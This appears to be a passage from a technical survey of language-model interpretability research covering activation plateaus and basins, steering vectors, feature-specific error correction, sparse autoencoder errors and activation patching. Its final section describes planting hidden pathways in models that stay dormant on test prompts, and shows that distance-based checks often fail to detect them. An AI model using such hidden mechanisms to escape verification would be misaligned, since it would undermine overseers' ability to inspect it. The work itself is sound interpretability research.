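The last column comes from a different test, in which Finlayson and colleagues drew circles, each through two activations, and passed the circles through several layers. Between two natural activations, the speed rose to a peak, which they call a barrier. Two Gaussian activations usually shared one basin, with no barrier between them.

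The speed at a single activation did not distinguish natural from Gaussian activations, so a low speed does not show that an activation is natural. Natural activations differ in that each tends to have its own basin. The speed result seems to conflict with the missing plateaus around random vectors in GPT-2, but that experiment used a different model, nearly all of its layers and a different measure.

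The barriers may arise because two activations from unrelated texts lead to different outputs, whereas two Gaussian activations may both lead to something generic. This explanation fits the finding that, after several layers, a sphere drawn through two natural activations had two lobes, one for each activation, while a sphere through two artificial ones had a single lobe. If it is right, the barriers show that the model separates meaningful inputs from one another, as the barriers between images of different classes do, but they give little information about a surface that the data lie on.

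There is also some direct evidence that later layers partly correct unnatural activations. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial activations into Llama, later layers at first lengthened them by unusual amounts, but after several more layers the amounts approached those for natural activations.

### Steering from one basin to another

Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues propose that it works by carrying an activation over a barrier into another basin. They tested this mainly by steering Llama 3.1 8B to continue English text in Chinese.

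Researchers averaged a model's layer 16 activations separately over English and Chinese Wikipedia pages and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. Along this direction they found two basins, one where activations led to English tokens and one where they led to Chinese tokens. It is not surprising that the basins match the languages, because the layers' output has to change quickly wherever the model switches language.

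A better test is whether the basins predict how strongly to steer. Finlayson and colleagues chose the strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed where the speed was lowest in the neighbouring basin. They compared this with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 other activations. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese. In the remaining cases it was neutral, such as punctuation.

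| Steering strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Other web text: Chinese | Other web text: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference of averages | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Tuned fixed strength | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Lowest speed in the next basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible strength for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

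The basin method beat the tuned strength by one to three percentage points on Chinese tokens. This is persuasive because the method chose almost every strength without using information about the output's language. But on Wikipedia it was ten points below the best possible result, so the centre of the basin is often not the best target.

They also steered Llama 3 8B Instruct towards refusal by moving only the first response token's activation into the refusal basin. The model refused to explain why the sky is blue, and the activations of later tokens tended to fall in the refusal basin too. People usually steer every token, but steering one well-chosen token may be enough in some cases.

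### Are feature directions special?

Plateaus could help a language model ignore noise. Many researchers think that language models store more features, such as "this text is French", than they have dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so each active feature causes faint false readings of others. A model that computes with such features has to ignore many faint readings at once but still respond to a clear one. It should therefore be more sensitive along a single feature's direction than along a mixture of several.

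Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and recorded the angle at which the change in the second-to-last layer passed a threshold. They did this for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the parts of a mixed perturbation along the two directions when it passes the threshold, each divided by the amount that direction needs on its own. They fitted the exponent $p$ in

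$$s_1^p + s_2^p = 1.$$

If $p=2$ and the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture has to be as long as a pure perturbation to reach the threshold. With $p=3$, it has to be 12% longer. As $p$ grows without limit, the extra length approaches 41%, and in that limit each direction has an independent threshold.

They took some of their candidate features from contrasting texts, for example by subtracting the average activation for sentences like "She ran home" from that for sentences like "He ran home". Others came from a search for directions that strongly affect later layers, and from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. They compared all of these with three controls:

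| Type of direction | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting texts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Search for strong effects | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The result for contrasting texts held in five more models from other families. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the candidate directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

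An exponent above 2 matters because the response can then single out more feature directions than the residual stream has dimensions. A quadratic response cannot, because with $p=2$ the response to a perturbation $v$ depends on $v^\top A v$ for some matrix $A$, which has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the residual stream has dimensions.

For a very small perturbation $v$, the squared change in the output is $v^\top J^\top J v$, where $J$ is the Jacobian at the activation. This is quadratic in $v$ for every network, so an exponent above 2 describes the edge of the plateau and cannot be found by measuring sensitivity at the activation itself.

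At $p=2.3$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only 5% longer than a pure perturbation to have the same effect, but one spread evenly over 100 perpendicular features has to be 35% longer. The exponents for true features may be higher, because the candidate directions only approximate them. In a small artificial network with known features, the true directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6.

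Because the effect in each pair is so small, a quadratic response could also produce it. If the two directions' effects on the later layer partly cancel, with a cosine of −0.09, an even mixture also has to be about 5% longer to produce the same change. This would explain the averages only if cancellation were more common than reinforcement among the contrasting texts but not among the controls. Reversing one direction in each pair would turn cancellation into reinforcement and so distinguish the two explanations.

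Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention an alternative in which natural activations may lie near a low-dimensional surface, and the layers may move nearby points back onto it without treating any fixed direction as a feature. They also report that searching for directions with the highest exponents did not recover features in early tests, so a high exponent may be necessary for a feature but is not sufficient.

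### Errors made by sparse autoencoders

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, found that replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction, which is close but not identical to the original, does more harm than a random error of equal size. If plateaus protected against small errors in general, the replacement should do little harm. In GPT-2 small, reconstructions of the residual stream changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors did, measured by KL divergence. Correcting the length of the reconstruction did not remove the difference. For autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

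The post and its comments offer several explanations. Autoencoders may leave out whole features, such as those active too often to fit into a sparse list. Their errors may also be concentrated on a few feature directions and so exceed the threshold for error correction, whereas random noise is nearly perpendicular to all of them. Or the comparison may be unfair, because natural activations vary far more in some directions than in others and random noise doesn't reflect this.

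The third explanation accounts for much of the difference. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) drew pairs of random vectors with the same covariance as natural activations and used the difference within each pair as the direction of the error. These errors disturbed the output much more than uniform noise did. At layer 6 they disturbed it about as much as the autoencoders' errors did, although the match varied between layers. The model is thus more sensitive in directions in which its activations vary, which resembles how image gradients align with the tangent space. However, the directions in which activations vary across a whole dataset are not the tangent directions at one activation, which is also true of hidden activations in image networks.

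Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in the earlier work on plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported that moving towards another natural activation changes the output sooner than moving towards a random vector. Both directions involved subtracting the original activation, which has a large effect by itself. Without the subtraction, the difference between natural and random targets nearly disappeared. Heimersheim has since added a note of lower confidence in that result to the earlier post. The correction does not affect the plateaus themselves.

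Missing features remain a plausible partial explanation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

The plateaus also depend on which learned directions are combined. Giglemiani and colleagues replaced each active direction in a natural activation with another that is active about equally often. The resulting activations had even weaker plateaus than Gaussian ones. When the replacements had realistic angles between them, the plateaus were about as strong as those of Gaussian activations, but still weaker than those of natural ones.

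### Patching through unused pathways

Researchers often test ideas about a model's mechanism by patching, which means copying part of an activation from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes as expected. If a small patch doesn't change the answer, the model may still use the patched direction, because the change may have been too small to leave the plateau.

Positive results can also mislead, because a patch can easily push activations outside their natural range, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from the point $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the disc. They prove that some such combination leaves the natural set unless the set is a box aligned with the coordinate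 axes. In language models, three common intervention methods all produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues also construct a case where it is not. A tiny network has three ReLU units and answers "A" if any of them is active:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
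| Natural A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B plus the average difference between A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B plus the average difference between A and B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that the first patch had triggered the network's normal way of recognising A.

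One response is to measure how far an activation has moved. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its altered activations kept a cosine above 0.99 with the originals. This is weak evidence that they stayed within their natural range, because pairs of natural activations at the same position usually had a cosine of at least 0.997. The paper's better argument is a control in which interventions at the next token position moved activations about equally far but had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence, so distance alone does not explain the result.

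The software library *reward-lens* (2026) automates such a check with the Mahalanobis distance. It flags a patched activation at a distance above 2, and counts it as harmful if the patch also has at least a tenth of the original effect. But for Gaussian data with $d$ coordinates, the typical distance is about $\sqrt d$. A natural activation with 1,000 coordinates would score about 32, so the rule flags nearly every activation unless the distance is rescaled. Whether a patch counts as harmful then depends almost entirely on the size of its effect, regardless of the mechanism that produces it.

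In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested distance checks against known answers by planting hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Each pathway has a threshold slightly above the highest value any test prompt produces, so none of the prompts triggers it, but an unnatural activation can. By switching the pathways off, they could see which successful interventions depended on them.

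Among successful interventions, distance to the nearest natural activation was a poor guide to which ones relied on a planted pathway. Its AUROC ranged from 20% to 62%, depending on the model, task and type of pathway. In most cases it was below 50%, meaning that the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change in activations alter the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

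Their own method instead forces every MLP neuron in later layers back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. The AUROC was 82% or more whenever a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the method became unreliable, with AUROCs from 39% to 94%.

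Methods that search for an effective patch are particularly prone to the problem. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find directions that carry chosen information, such as whether a subject is male or female. When researchers planted pathways that push individual neurons out of range, 81–100% of the method's successes on the gender task came mainly from those pathways.

Planted pathways do not show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The exception came when Liu and Chen barred the search in Qwen2.5-7B from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, and 49 of 154 successes on a subject–verb agreement test relied on such neurons. The low rate for standard interventions is encouraging for ordinary patching on simple tasks, but the check for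 out-of-range neurons caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of activations was unnatural.

Researchers can also penalize unnatural activity during the search. Grant and colleagues penalize distance from natural activations that carry the intended information. This reduced the divergence in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy, but a small distance does not rule out a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen penalize unnatural activity in later layers. On the gender task in GPT-2 small, at least 98.5% of successes came mainly from planted pathways without the penalty, compared with less than 5% with it. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they kept the search from using the genuine signal, 92–100% of the remaining successes still came mainly from the planted pathways.
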